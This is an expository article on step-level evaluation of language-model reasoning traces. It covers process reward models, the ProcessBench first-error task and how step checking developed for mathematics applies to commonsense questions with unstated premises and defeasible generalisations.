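# Step-level evaluation of commonsense reasoning: what carries over from mathematics

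## What step-level evaluation is and why it began with mathematics

Step-level evaluation checks each part of a language model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. Language models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. This text is the *reasoning trace*, and a *step* is one segment of it, usually a sentence or a paragraph, that a person or a program judges as a unit. Researchers use step judgements to choose between rival solutions and to find out whether a model that answers correctly has also reasoned correctly. They developed the methods mostly on mathematics and computer code. It is much less clear how well the methods work for *commonsense inference*, drawing a plausible conclusion about an everyday situation from knowledge that the question does not state.

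### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Take a school word problem. Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pens, gives away 9 pens and splits the rest equally among 3 friends. How many pens does each friend get? Suppose a model writes:

1. 4 packs of 6 pens make 4 × 6 = 24 pens.
2. After giving away 9, Maya has 24 − 9 = 12 pens.
3. Each friend gets 12 ÷ 3 = 4 pens.

The right answer is 5, so scoring only the answer marks this solution wrong without showing where it failed. Scoring the steps shows that the working was correct until line 2, where the subtraction should have given 15. If line 3 had read "12 ÷ 3 = 5", the two mistakes would have cancelled out, and the solution would have earned full marks for its answer. A flawed trace that still ends in the right answer is called a *process error*, and answer scoring misses all such errors.

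In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish a step's *groundedness* from its *validity*. A step is grounded if the question or outside evidence supports its facts, and valid if it follows from the steps and facts before it. "4 packs of 8 pens" would be ungrounded because the question gives 6 pens per pack. "24 − 9 = 12" uses the right facts but is invalid because the answer is 15.

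### The first-error task and its F1 score

A grader could defend marking line 3 of the pens solution either correct or incorrect. The line follows from line 2, since 12 ÷ 3 is 4, but no friend should get 4 pens. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this dispute in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, by asking only for the earliest wrong step, or for a statement that there is none. This is the *first-error task*, and the correct response for the pens solution is "line 2".

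Stopping at the first error also limits the work of labelling. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out that a person without an answer key must find the first mistake anyway to call a solution wrong. Researchers treat the remaining steps differently. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) mark everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) delete the steps after the first error from their training data.

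The usual summary figure is the *first-error F1*. Let $a_c$ be the share of fully correct traces on which a scorer reports no error, and $a_f$ the share of flawed traces on which it names the right step. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_c\,a_f}{a_c + a_f}$$

A scorer with 90% on correct traces and 10% on flawed ones gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, or 18%. The plain average would be 50%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower number, so a scorer cannot do well by approving everything. Some real scorers come close to doing just that. One that Zhang and colleagues trained approved 95.0% of the correct traces in the hardest part of ProcessBench and located 4.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7%. (Readers who know F1 from classification should note that the ingredients here are accuracies on two groups of traces, where the ordinary F1 combines precision and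 recall.)

### PRMs, ORMs, judge models and best-of-N

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns only from whether final answers are right, and it gives a whole trace one score. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from labels on steps and scores each step. Both are usually language models that researchers have fine-tuned on a yes-or-no question. For a trace with $K$ steps, where $y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and $r_i$ is the PRM's estimate that it is correct, training minimises the cross-entropy

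$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

An ORM has the same loss with a single term. The practical difference is how $y$ is obtained. A program can label a solution by comparing final answers, but step labels require a person or a substitute for one.

A *judge model* is a general language model prompted to find errors in a trace. It needs no special training, and it can reason at length before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues attribute the best judges' lead over PRMs on ProcessBench to that extra reasoning.

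The most common use of a scorer is *best-of-N*: sample N traces for the same problem, keep the one the scorer rates highest, and check its answer. With a PRM, this requires combining the step scores into a single score for each trace. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, use the lowest step score. The choice matters for long traces, since ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60 but a minimum of 0.95.

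Wang and colleagues use a question from a Hungarian national school exam to show why scoring individual steps can help. The question asks for the 13th term of a sequence, and the correct answer is −18. Their outcome reward model (ORM) gave 0.73 to a solution that ended in −18 and 0.84 to one that ended in −8, so it would have picked the wrong one. Their process reward model (PRM) gave the last step 0.93 in the −18 solution and 0.38 in the −8 solution.

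### From hand labels to rollouts and back

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The kind of supervision hardly affected final answers. A model trained only on answer correctness got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. The traces differed more. When the final answer was right, annotators still found a bad step in 19.8% of the first model's traces and 11.4% of the second's. These figures are uncertain because they depend on how the raters' judgments are combined. The 19.8% would be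 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one were enough.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison on a larger scale and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and their dataset, *PRM800K*, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most from each label, the researchers chose to label solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. With up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the PRM picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, the ORM 72.4%, and a majority vote 69.6%. The two reward models had learned from different training sets, so that gap alone is weak evidence for step labels, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K solutions are too short for step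 labels to make much difference there, which would explain why this result differs from DeepMind's.

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* labels them automatically. Wang and colleagues define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they cut the trace just after it and have another model, the *completer*, write several endings, called *rollouts*. A *hard* label marks the step correct if at least one rollout reaches the known answer, while a *soft* label is the fraction of rollouts that do.

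Suppose a completer receives the first two lines of the pens solution and writes eight endings. Seven continue from 12 pens and answer 4. In the eighth, the completer goes back, redoes the subtraction and answers 5. The soft label for line 2 is then 1/8, and the hard label is "correct", even though the line states 24 − 9 = 12. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of self-correction as a source of inflated labels. Labels can also be too low. *SCAN* (2025) notes that completers make mistakes of their own, and a weak one can fail from a correct step.

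Wang and colleagues compared their hard labels with 160 GSM8K steps that they had marked by hand, and 86% matched. This figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the training labels, which came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight rollouts per step, whereas the labels in the comparison came from a 70-billion-parameter completer with four. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate in the same check, probably because each one is another chance to reach the correct answer from a bad step. This is a bigger worry on multiple-choice questions, where a rollout can guess.

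Zhang and colleagues later put the labelling methods side by side, with PRMs trained on rollout labels, on labels from a judge model and on human labels from PRM800K:

| Source of labels | Training samples | First-error F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

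The order reverses between the last two columns. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote beat all three scorers at 66.2%, so that column may show little more than that the scorers were equally unhelpful. The F1 differences are large. Zhang and colleagues explain them by noting that a rollout measures the chance that a particular completer will go on to succeed, not whether the current step is correct. Best-of-N has a related weakness as a test of PRMs. It rewards a scorer for choosing a trace with bad working and a right answer, so a scorer's ability to find errors should be tested directly.

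ProcessBench, built for that purpose, contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from four mathematics datasets. Because models break their text into paragraphs inconsistently, Zheng and colleagues first had a language model re-divide every solution into logically complete steps. Three experts with doctoral-level training then looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added more experts, up to a fifth, until three agreed.

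### Why mathematics and code came first

Lee and Hockenmaier trace step-by-step reasoning in language models back to factual and commonsense questions, which require a solver to combine several pieces of information. Yet they find that the datasets for training and testing step scorers cover either very simple tasks or narrow domains such as olympiad mathematics. Several features of mathematics and code help explain this pattern.

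The problem states its premises. The question contains everything that line 1 of the pens solution needs, so a grader can check groundedness by rereading two sentences. Nearly all of the remaining work is checking validity.

Mathematical answers are also unique and easy to compare. In GSM8K every answer is a whole number, so a program can grade it by matching strings. Automatic answer checks supplied the labels for ORMs, let Lightman and colleagues pick out wrong-answer solutions for their labellers, and made rollouts possible, since a rollout is useful only if there is a known answer to compare it with. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training in general, noting that programs can compare mathematical answers and run code, while open-ended questions may have several good answers whose quality depends on context.

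Then there are mechanical checks on the steps themselves. Anyone can redo a subtraction, and a computer can run a piece of code. Formal logic goes further, as Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, show with a small example. The premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and the question is whether C follows. Suppose a model writes:

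- Step 1: from A and "A implies B", conclude B.
- Step 2: from B and "A implies B", conclude C.

C does follow from the premises, but step 2 cites the wrong rule. To catch this, a solver called Z3 takes the premises that a step cites, adds the *negation* of its conclusion, and searches for a way to make them all true. Z3 finds none for step 1, so that step is valid, but it finds one for step 2 (B true, C false), so that step fails. Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps with Z3 and a second tool, the proof assistant Isabelle, without human labels or rollouts. Training on those labels made PRMs better at judging steps in mathematics written in prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B ranks a correct step above an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3%.

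The last feature is that people who grade mathematics have learned the same rules, so two annotators who disagree about 24 − 9 can settle it by doing the calculation.

### How far the explanation holds

All of these advantages shrink as problems get harder. Even for easy problems, it is easy to overstate the advantage of having a unique answer, because different solutions can reach it. A geometry problem may have an algebraic solution and a purely visual one, with no step in common.

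This is a serious problem only for graders that compare steps with a reference solution. Wang and colleagues tried labelling a step as correct when it matched or followed from a step in a reference solution, and accuracy was between 61.3% and 75.6%. Rollouts, which place no restriction on the route, reached 85.0% in that comparison. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave trained scorers several correct solutions to the same problem. PRMs averaged 95.3, close to the human score of 96.2. These cases contain no wrong steps, though, so a scorer that approves everything will pass. MetaMath-13B, which scored only 49.4 on the whole benchmark, got 99.5 on this part.

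Human labels are less reliable than the pencil example suggests. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations because the annotators disagreed with others too often or the problems were ambiguous. Labellers for PRM800K had to agree with at least 75% of the gold labels, but that requirement doesn't establish how accurate the dataset is. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because fewer than three of five experts agreed. The experts first worked without an answer key, but they became so hesitant on the harder problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Their labelling was therefore *reference-based*, meaning they could see the correct answer, whereas the models under test worked *reference-free*, without the solutions the experts were given.

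A right answer is also weaker evidence of sound working when the problem is harder. ProcessBench started with equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, and the experts then found errors in many of the right-answer ones. The last two columns below give the share of solutions in the benchmark on which the first three experts already agreed, separately for those judged flawed and those judged correct.

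| Problems | Right-answer solutions | Of these, flawed | Share flawed | Quick agreement, flawed traces | Quick agreement, correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The often-quoted 51.8% for Omni-MATH is 259 of the 500 solutions with correct final answers. The benchmark has 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions in all, so those 259 are about a quarter of the total. Across all four datasets, the share among solutions with correct final answers is 521 of 1,700, or about 31%. Including the solutions that the team discarded could raise or lower these shares. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024 or earlier.

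Even so, the trend is steep. On grade-school problems, a right answer is good evidence of good steps, so ORMs and rollouts can use the answer key to judge steps. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. On olympiad problems, a right answer is much weaker evidence. The first methods worked well partly because researchers tried them on problems where right answers usually came with good steps.

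However hard the problem, a mathematical step can in principle be checked against stated premises by accepted rules. Experts may run out of time or patience, as the discarded 30% suggests, but they agree on what would show whether the step is correct.

### Step checking in mathematics in 2026

Researchers still use ProcessBench and its F1 score, and they still argue about labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports a method that beats an ordinary PRM by 9.2% on the benchmark under the same training set-up. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, Zhang and colleagues' 2025 model, had the best result in the paper's comparison, and it was trained on far more step-level data. Good step labels remain hard to replace, because a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, a machine-made substitute for step annotations, did very badly.

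Prompted judges were well ahead of PRMs by the end of 2024. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9%, against 61.9% for GPT-4o and 56.5% for the best PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested. Newer tests give more reason to doubt prompted judges. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (February 2026), Zheng, Zhai and colleagues introduced ReasoningMath-Plus, 150 problems that each come with a short list of assertions any correct solution has to make. They compared several judge models with human graders and chose Gemini-3-Pro, which agreed with the graders best. Its correlation with the human grades was 0.64, which is high enough to be useful but far too low to treat the model as interchangeable with a person.

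On the same benchmark, models score up to 5.8 out of 10 for answers and at most 5.14 on a combined score in which the reasoning counts for 70%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring formula, which deducts points for early errors and for traces much longer or shorter than the reference. A sound but wordy solution therefore loses marks too, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much answer scores overstate the models' ability.

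Work on code has developed similarly. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (October 2026) uses rollouts to label the reasoning steps of a model that writes software tests. In a manual check of 450 labels, 46 needed correction, an error rate of about 10%, even though a computer can run the finished tests.

Some researchers prefer to avoid learned scorers wherever a program can do the checking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM is itself a model that can be gamed and is hard to inspect, and proposes programmed checks on each step instead. The paper also notes that PRMs are difficult to apply to agentic work, where a model acts over many turns, because a single action is seldom clearly right or wrong and researchers have to estimate its correctness from the eventual outcome.

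## What changes when a step depends on world knowledge

A grader can check every line of the pens solution using only the question and arithmetic. Everyday questions state much less of what a solver needs. For *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) collected 2,421 reasoning traces that small language models wrote for commonsense questions, and marked the first error in each flawed trace by hand. One of the questions asks which colour of car upholstery is more comfortable for someone living in a desert: ecru, red, black or navy. The answer is ecru, a pale beige.

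### The upholstery question

One way to reach that answer uses a little physics:

1. The desert sun heats the inside of a car, seats included.
2. Pale surfaces reflect more sunlight than dark ones, so they heat up less.
3. Ecru is the palest of the four colours.
4. An ecru seat will therefore stay coolest and be the most comfortable.

Another needs only the memory of a hot car:

1. A black seat that has stood in the summer sun is painful to sit on.
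2. Navy is almost as dark as black, so a navy seat will be about as bad.
3. A red seat is less dark, but it still gets hotter than a cream one.
4. That leaves ecru.

Both derivations are sound by everyday standards, and they have hardly a premise in common. The trace in ReTraceQA starts like the physics derivation and then goes wrong. Shortened, it runs:

1. Deserts are hot and sunny, so the upholstery should reflect heat well.
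2. Ecru is very light, almost white. It would not reflect much heat.

Molfese and colleagues class the mistake in step 2 as a reasoning error because the step describes ecru correctly but draws a conclusion that does not follow. On this reading, the step is grounded but invalid. Another grader might call its second sentence a false statement about ecru, which would make the step ungrounded. The trace includes no premise about pale colours and heat, so graders cannot tell whether the model had the wrong fact or misapplied the right one. Labelling rules therefore need to specify how to classify such cases.

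### Premises that nobody states

The physics derivation also omits premises, including that the car is in the sun and that people dislike hot seats. Some missing premises are that something is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts that the computer scientist John McCarthy noticed that people solving a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe assume there is no bridge.

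An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is an *enthymeme*, a term that goes back to Aristotle. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) describe how its meaning has shifted in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*. Logicians long treated an enthymeme as a syllogism with a missing line that a reader could restore to make the argument valid. Later accounts treat it as reasoning that holds unless contrary evidence turns up, and in which the author leaves something out because the audience can supply it. Feng and Hunter (2026) state in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* that real-world arguments are normally enthymemes.

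One remedy is to add the missing premises and then check the logic, as Feng and Hunter's system does. A language model proposes the missing premises, a parser and a translator turn the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. Z3 does much the same job as this solver in Kamoi and colleagues' work, but there the problem stated every premise. A pass means much less when a model can add premises, because almost any step will pass with a suitable addition. For example, adding "near-white colours reflect little heat" to the flawed trace makes step 2 valid.

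Real arguments also rely on unstated premises. Pastor and Oostdijk analyse a tweet whose writer does not want a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The conclusion follows once the reader adds the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility. Checking steps like these mostly means deciding whether the missing premise is true and fits the case, and the remaining logic is usually trivial.

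### Generalisations with exceptions

The premises that people leave out tend to be generalisations, such as "Pale surfaces stay cooler". In *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (Becker, Korfhage and Frank, 2019), annotators connected pairs of statements from short argumentative texts by adding as few simple sentences as possible. Of the material they added, 84% was generic, meaning it described a class or kind of thing, compared with 64% in the texts themselves. Agreement on these categories was only fair, so the percentages are rough.

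A generic statement can be true despite exceptions, as "Birds fly" is despite penguins. It can also sound false even when it holds in most cases. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example "Canadians are right-handed", which sounds false although most Canadians are. A grader therefore can't refute a generic premise with one counterexample or confirm it by counting cases.

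Inferences from such premises are *defeasible*. The premises give good support to the conclusion, but they could be true and the conclusion false. Deduction has a property called monotonicity that defeasible reasoning lacks. If a conclusion $\varphi$ follows from a set of premises $\Gamma$, it still follows after adding any further facts $\Delta$:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash \varphi$$

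New facts about Maya's pens can change the answer, 24 − 9 = 15, only by contradicting something the question states, for example if one pack was a pen short. But new facts can overturn the answer to the upholstery question even when everything the question states remains true. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, for example if someone measures the four seats and finds the ecru one hottest. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between premises and conclusion. If the car is always parked in an underground garage, that isn't evidence against the ecru seat, but its colour is no longer a reason to choose it. Learning that the owner has started parking on the street would restore the original conclusion.

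*DERELAB* (2026) tests models on this kind of revision by revealing facts one at a time. An ideal reasoner changes its conclusion when a new fact bears on it and keeps it when the fact is irrelevant, so in step-level evaluation a withdrawn conclusion is not necessarily an error. A model may reasonably write that the ecru seat will be cooler, then withdraw that conclusion after taking the garage into account.

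Language models have had trouble with exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models problems built on 20 patterns of inference with generics. Most models either confused defeasible with deductive inference or read generics as universal statements. Among models that scored above 75% when answering directly, asking them to write out their reasoning before answering reduced accuracy by 11.14% on average, though the effect varied widely between models. A judge model with these faults might reject "pale seats stay cooler" because some pale seats don't. The evidence for that is indirect, because Kirkpatrick and Sterken deliberately excluded background knowledge by supplying every premise, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are still a good reason to include exceptions when testing a current judge.

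### Several routes and the most plausible answer

The two upholstery derivations suggest that commonsense questions allow more solution paths than mathematics does. *mSCoRe* (Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen, 2025) draws that contrast, while *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) holds that most reasoning problems of any kind have many solution paths. The contrast is easy to exaggerate. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), two workers broke each of 50 yes-or-no questions into steps, and 44 of the 50 pairs took the same path. The workers saw the facts that the question's writer had in mind, which must have made their paths more alike. But when experts answered 100 questions, looking at the prepared steps for only 14% of them, their strategy still matched those steps 86% of the time.

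A more important difference is that two reasonable everyday derivations can contradict each other, while two valid mathematical derivations from the same consistent premises never do. A standard example, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken include in their tests, concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, so each fact supports a conclusion that the other opposes, and the proper response is to draw neither. There is also a reasonable case for black upholstery, because desert nights are cold and a seat that has been in the sun all day will be warmer in the evening. Ecru is still the better choice because daytime heat is the more common worry.

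When a step depends on world knowledge, the right answer is the most plausible option, and the others may still be possible. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, give the example of a falling wine glass, which will very likely break but could bounce if it lands on a trampoline. They took 250 questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQa, a set about social situations. Five people rated each option separately, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). For 22.4% of the questions, the highest-rated option was not the official answer. One question asks how Ash feels after retaking a failed test and making up for it. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer.

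When people saw all the options together, the majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% of cases, so most official answers are defensible as the best of the listed options. This affects how steps are judged. The step "red would be bearable" is not false, and the model goes wrong only if it stops there without comparing red with the other options. Adding white to the list would make ecru the wrong answer without changing any fact about ecru, whereas the answer to the pens problem is 5 whatever other numbers are listed.

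### How much may go unsaid

Writers leave out what they expect readers to fill in, so whether a step has a gap depends partly on who is reading. In a scored example from *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024), an argument that a suit of armour conducts electricity gets 5s for the truth and relevance of its premises but 3 for completeness. It omits the fact that armour is made of metal, which many readers would think too obvious to mention.

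People differ over what is obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people. Participants marked whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. A writer who leaves out a premise makes a guess similar to the second judgment. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and everyone expected most others to. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 of 21 agreed. People agree more often on plain, literal statements than on aphorisms like that one. "Pale surfaces stay cooler in the sun" is probably safe to omit, but a premise about what most people find comfortable may need to be stated.

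Training does not remove the disagreement. In *Annotating Implicit Reasoning in Arguments with Causal Links* (2021), three experts judged 100 attempts to spell out the reasoning between a premise and a claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.46 on whether the premise followed and 0.44 on the quality of the reasoning. They rated 45 of the 100 as high quality. Some disagreements come from how people read a sentence. "Some of the seats are hot" suggests that others are not, and annotators who accept that suggestion say it follows from the text. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists this kind of suggestion as a source of disagreement.

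Mathematicians skip steps as well. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that what a proof may leave implicit depends on the context and on consensus among mathematicians. Commonsense reasoning differs only in degree, but the difference is large in practice. A reader who doubts a step in a proof can ask for the missing lemma and check it, but questioning a step in the upholstery trace produces another generalisation with its own exceptions.

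A more radical objection is that the method of analysis creates the gaps. *The Problem of Missing Premises* reports Dan Levi's 1995 suggestion that premises seem to be missing only because analysts insist on forcing arguments into premises and conclusions. Few people seem to have pursued the idea. Step-level evaluation needs separate units to judge, so it can hardly adopt this view, but some "gaps" in a trace may still come from dividing it into steps.

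### What space, time and causes add

Spatial steps often assume a viewpoint. Suppose a question includes the statement "The lamp is to the left of the sofa," and a model infers that someone sitting on the sofa should reach left to switch it on. If "left" describes the view of a person facing the sofa, the sitter has to reach right. The statement is true on either reading, but the step is correct only if "left" means the sitter's left.

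Temporal steps lean on typical durations. "Omar put a frozen pizza in the oven at 6:00, so it will be ready by 6:30" is reasonable, though the question gives no cooking time to check it against. It also takes for granted that the oven stays on. Deciding what stays the same after an event is the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met in the 1960s when they tried to program reasoning about change. Their remedy was a presumption that conditions persist unless something alters them. That presumption weakens with time. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes a reasoning program, gives it a cut-off. The program may assume that something true at time $t_0$ still holds at time $t$ only while

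$$\delta^{\,t-t_0} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. With a $\delta$ of 0.9 per hour, the assumption lasts about six and a half hours. Human graders have no such formula, and the right rate would differ for a hot oven and a parked car.

Causal steps depend on background conditions. "Lena flipped the switch, so the light came on" requires a working bulb and a power supply. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *qualification problem*. One has to presume that an action will succeed once a few essential conditions hold. Nobody can list every condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because there are exceptions that nobody has met or imagined. A grader who demanded the full list would fail every causal step. New information can also change how strong a causal claim is. In an example from *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first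 modeling the question scenario* (2021), learning that a glass fell on a pillow makes the expected outcome less likely. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) says that any measure of causal strength should rise with supporting facts and fall with defeating ones. A correct-or-incorrect label can't record these differences in degree.

The upholstery answer depends on all of these without stating them. The seats have to be where the sun reaches them, the car has to stand in the sun long enough to heat up, and nothing must block the light. A program can check steps like these only in artificial settings where every premise is explicit.

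### Four common question sets

ReTraceQA takes its questions from four older datasets, which researchers use widely to test commonsense reasoning.

| Question set | Format | What it asks of a reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Five options | Tell apart everyday concepts that are closely related |
| OpenBookQA | Four options | Apply an elementary science fact to a particular case |
| QASC | Eight options | Combine several facts |
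| StrategyQA | Yes or no | Work out which steps the question needs, then take them |

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) drew its questions from ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Crowd workers were given several concepts with the same relation to one source concept, and wrote questions that single out each in turn. The wrong options in the resulting 12,247 questions are often near misses, which probably makes the most plausible answer harder to identify. Molfese and colleagues discarded 238 of their 1,137 CommonsenseQA items (21%) for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong official answer, compared with between 4% and 9% of the items in their other three sets.

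The upholstery question follows OpenBookQA's four-option format. Some questions in that set need very little reasoning. One asks what magma contains, and offers particles of iron, loads of leaves, soda and Silly Putty. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), which introduced the set, reports that all of its trained neural models without outside knowledge answered the same 172 of 500 questions correctly. In its examples of these questions, the right option usually contained a word close in meaning to a word in the question. A correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that the working is sound.

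Answering a QASC question takes a chain of facts, and each link can add another unstated assumption. The questions in StrategyQA, built by Geva and colleagues, don't state the steps needed to answer them. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" doesn't mention dates, but answering it requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then comparing the two. The 2,780 questions need about three steps on average. Workers also attached Wikipedia paragraphs to the steps that require a fact, so a grader can check those steps for groundedness. The questions were meant to have definite answers, or at least very likely ones. For example, the expected answer to "Does wood conduct electricity?" is no, even though damp wood can.

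### Simple questions with hidden demands

A short question can require a fair amount of reasoning. One CommonsenseQA question is "Where do all animals live?", and the options are the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. Recalling where animals live isn't enough to answer it, because some live in meadows and zoos. A solver also has to notice the word "all" and look for exceptions.

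In *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much outside knowledge a question requires. They had Llama 3.1 8B write several reasoning traces for each question and kept the trace that reached the right answer with the fewest separate pieces of knowledge. They measured difficulty by counting the pieces in that trace that the question didn't already contain. They then sorted each question set by this count and compared models' accuracy on the easiest and hardest thirds when the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

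| Question set | Llama 3.1, easiest third | Llama 3.1, hardest third | Gap | Gemma 2, easiest third | Gemma 2, hardest third | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.1% | 59.3% | 24.8 | 87.3% | 67.7% | 19.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.6% | 67.5% | 21.1 | 92.8% | 83.1% | 9.7 |
| QASC | 83.4% | 68.8% | 14.6 | 84.1% | 70.5% | 13.6 |

The widest gap, 24.8 percentage points, is in CommonsenseQA, which Lian and colleagues class as a test of knowledge more than reasoning. The cause is uncertain. The difficulty measure came from Llama 3.1, whose gaps are larger than Gemma 2's in every row, so the measure may partly reflect what Llama finds hard. Faulty questions could also account for some of the gap. Palta and colleagues found CommonsenseQA items where the top-rated option was not the official answer. Nine language models averaged 63.4% on those items and 82.8% on the rest, while people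 scored 70.4% and 92.6%. An ambiguous question may well take more facts to settle, so ambiguity, more than the difficulty of the reasoning, could put it in the hardest third.

The wording of a question doesn't reliably indicate how many steps a good answer needs. A two-line trace may be complete for the magma question but leave out the comparison needed to decide the animal question.

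## Deciding what counts as a correct step

Two graders who agree on every fact about the ecru seat can still disagree about whether a step is correct if they define "correct" differently. Under some published definitions, a true statement is an error if the question doesn't contain it. Under others, a trace made up mostly of true but pointless remarks would pass.

### Groundedness, validity, coherence and utility

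Lee and Hockenmaier sort the definitions into four criteria: groundedness, validity, *coherence* (whether earlier steps supply what a step needs), and *utility* (whether the step helps to reach the right answer). The pens problem can illustrate all four.

| Criterion | A step passes if | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | it is true according to the query | "4 packs of 8 pens make 32 pens" |
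| Validity | it follows from what came before | "24 − 9 = 12" |
| Coherence | earlier steps have prepared for it | "Each friend gets 15 ÷ 3 = 5 pens", as the opening line |
| Utility | it contributes to the right answer | "6 packs would have made 36 pens" |

A step can pass one criterion and fail another. The incoherent opening line is valid because 15 ÷ 3 follows from the question, but the 15 appears without explanation. In the literature, utility can mean either progress along a known solution or the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, which rollouts estimate.

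Groundedness in this sense works poorly for everyday questions. The "query" is everything the model receives, including any retrieved documents, but an everyday question may be one sentence with no documents. Lee and Hockenmaier discuss the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The step is ungrounded if the query gives the correct year, 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76. If neither the query nor the earlier steps mention these dates, the step is still false, but neither criterion catches it. A commonsense trace can easily contain such steps because the question states so little.

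Validity can be defined strictly or loosely. The strict definition requires the earlier steps to entail the new step, which hardly any everyday inference would satisfy without extra premises. The loose definition only requires that the new step not contradict the earlier ones, so almost any new claim passes, true or false.

Some researchers also use the term *faithfulness*, with different meanings. *Measuring AI Reasoning* uses it for whether a trace reflects what the model relied on internally, and treats that as separate from whether the reasoning is sound. Other work uses it for agreement with a supplied text. Only the second meaning concerns whether a step is correct.

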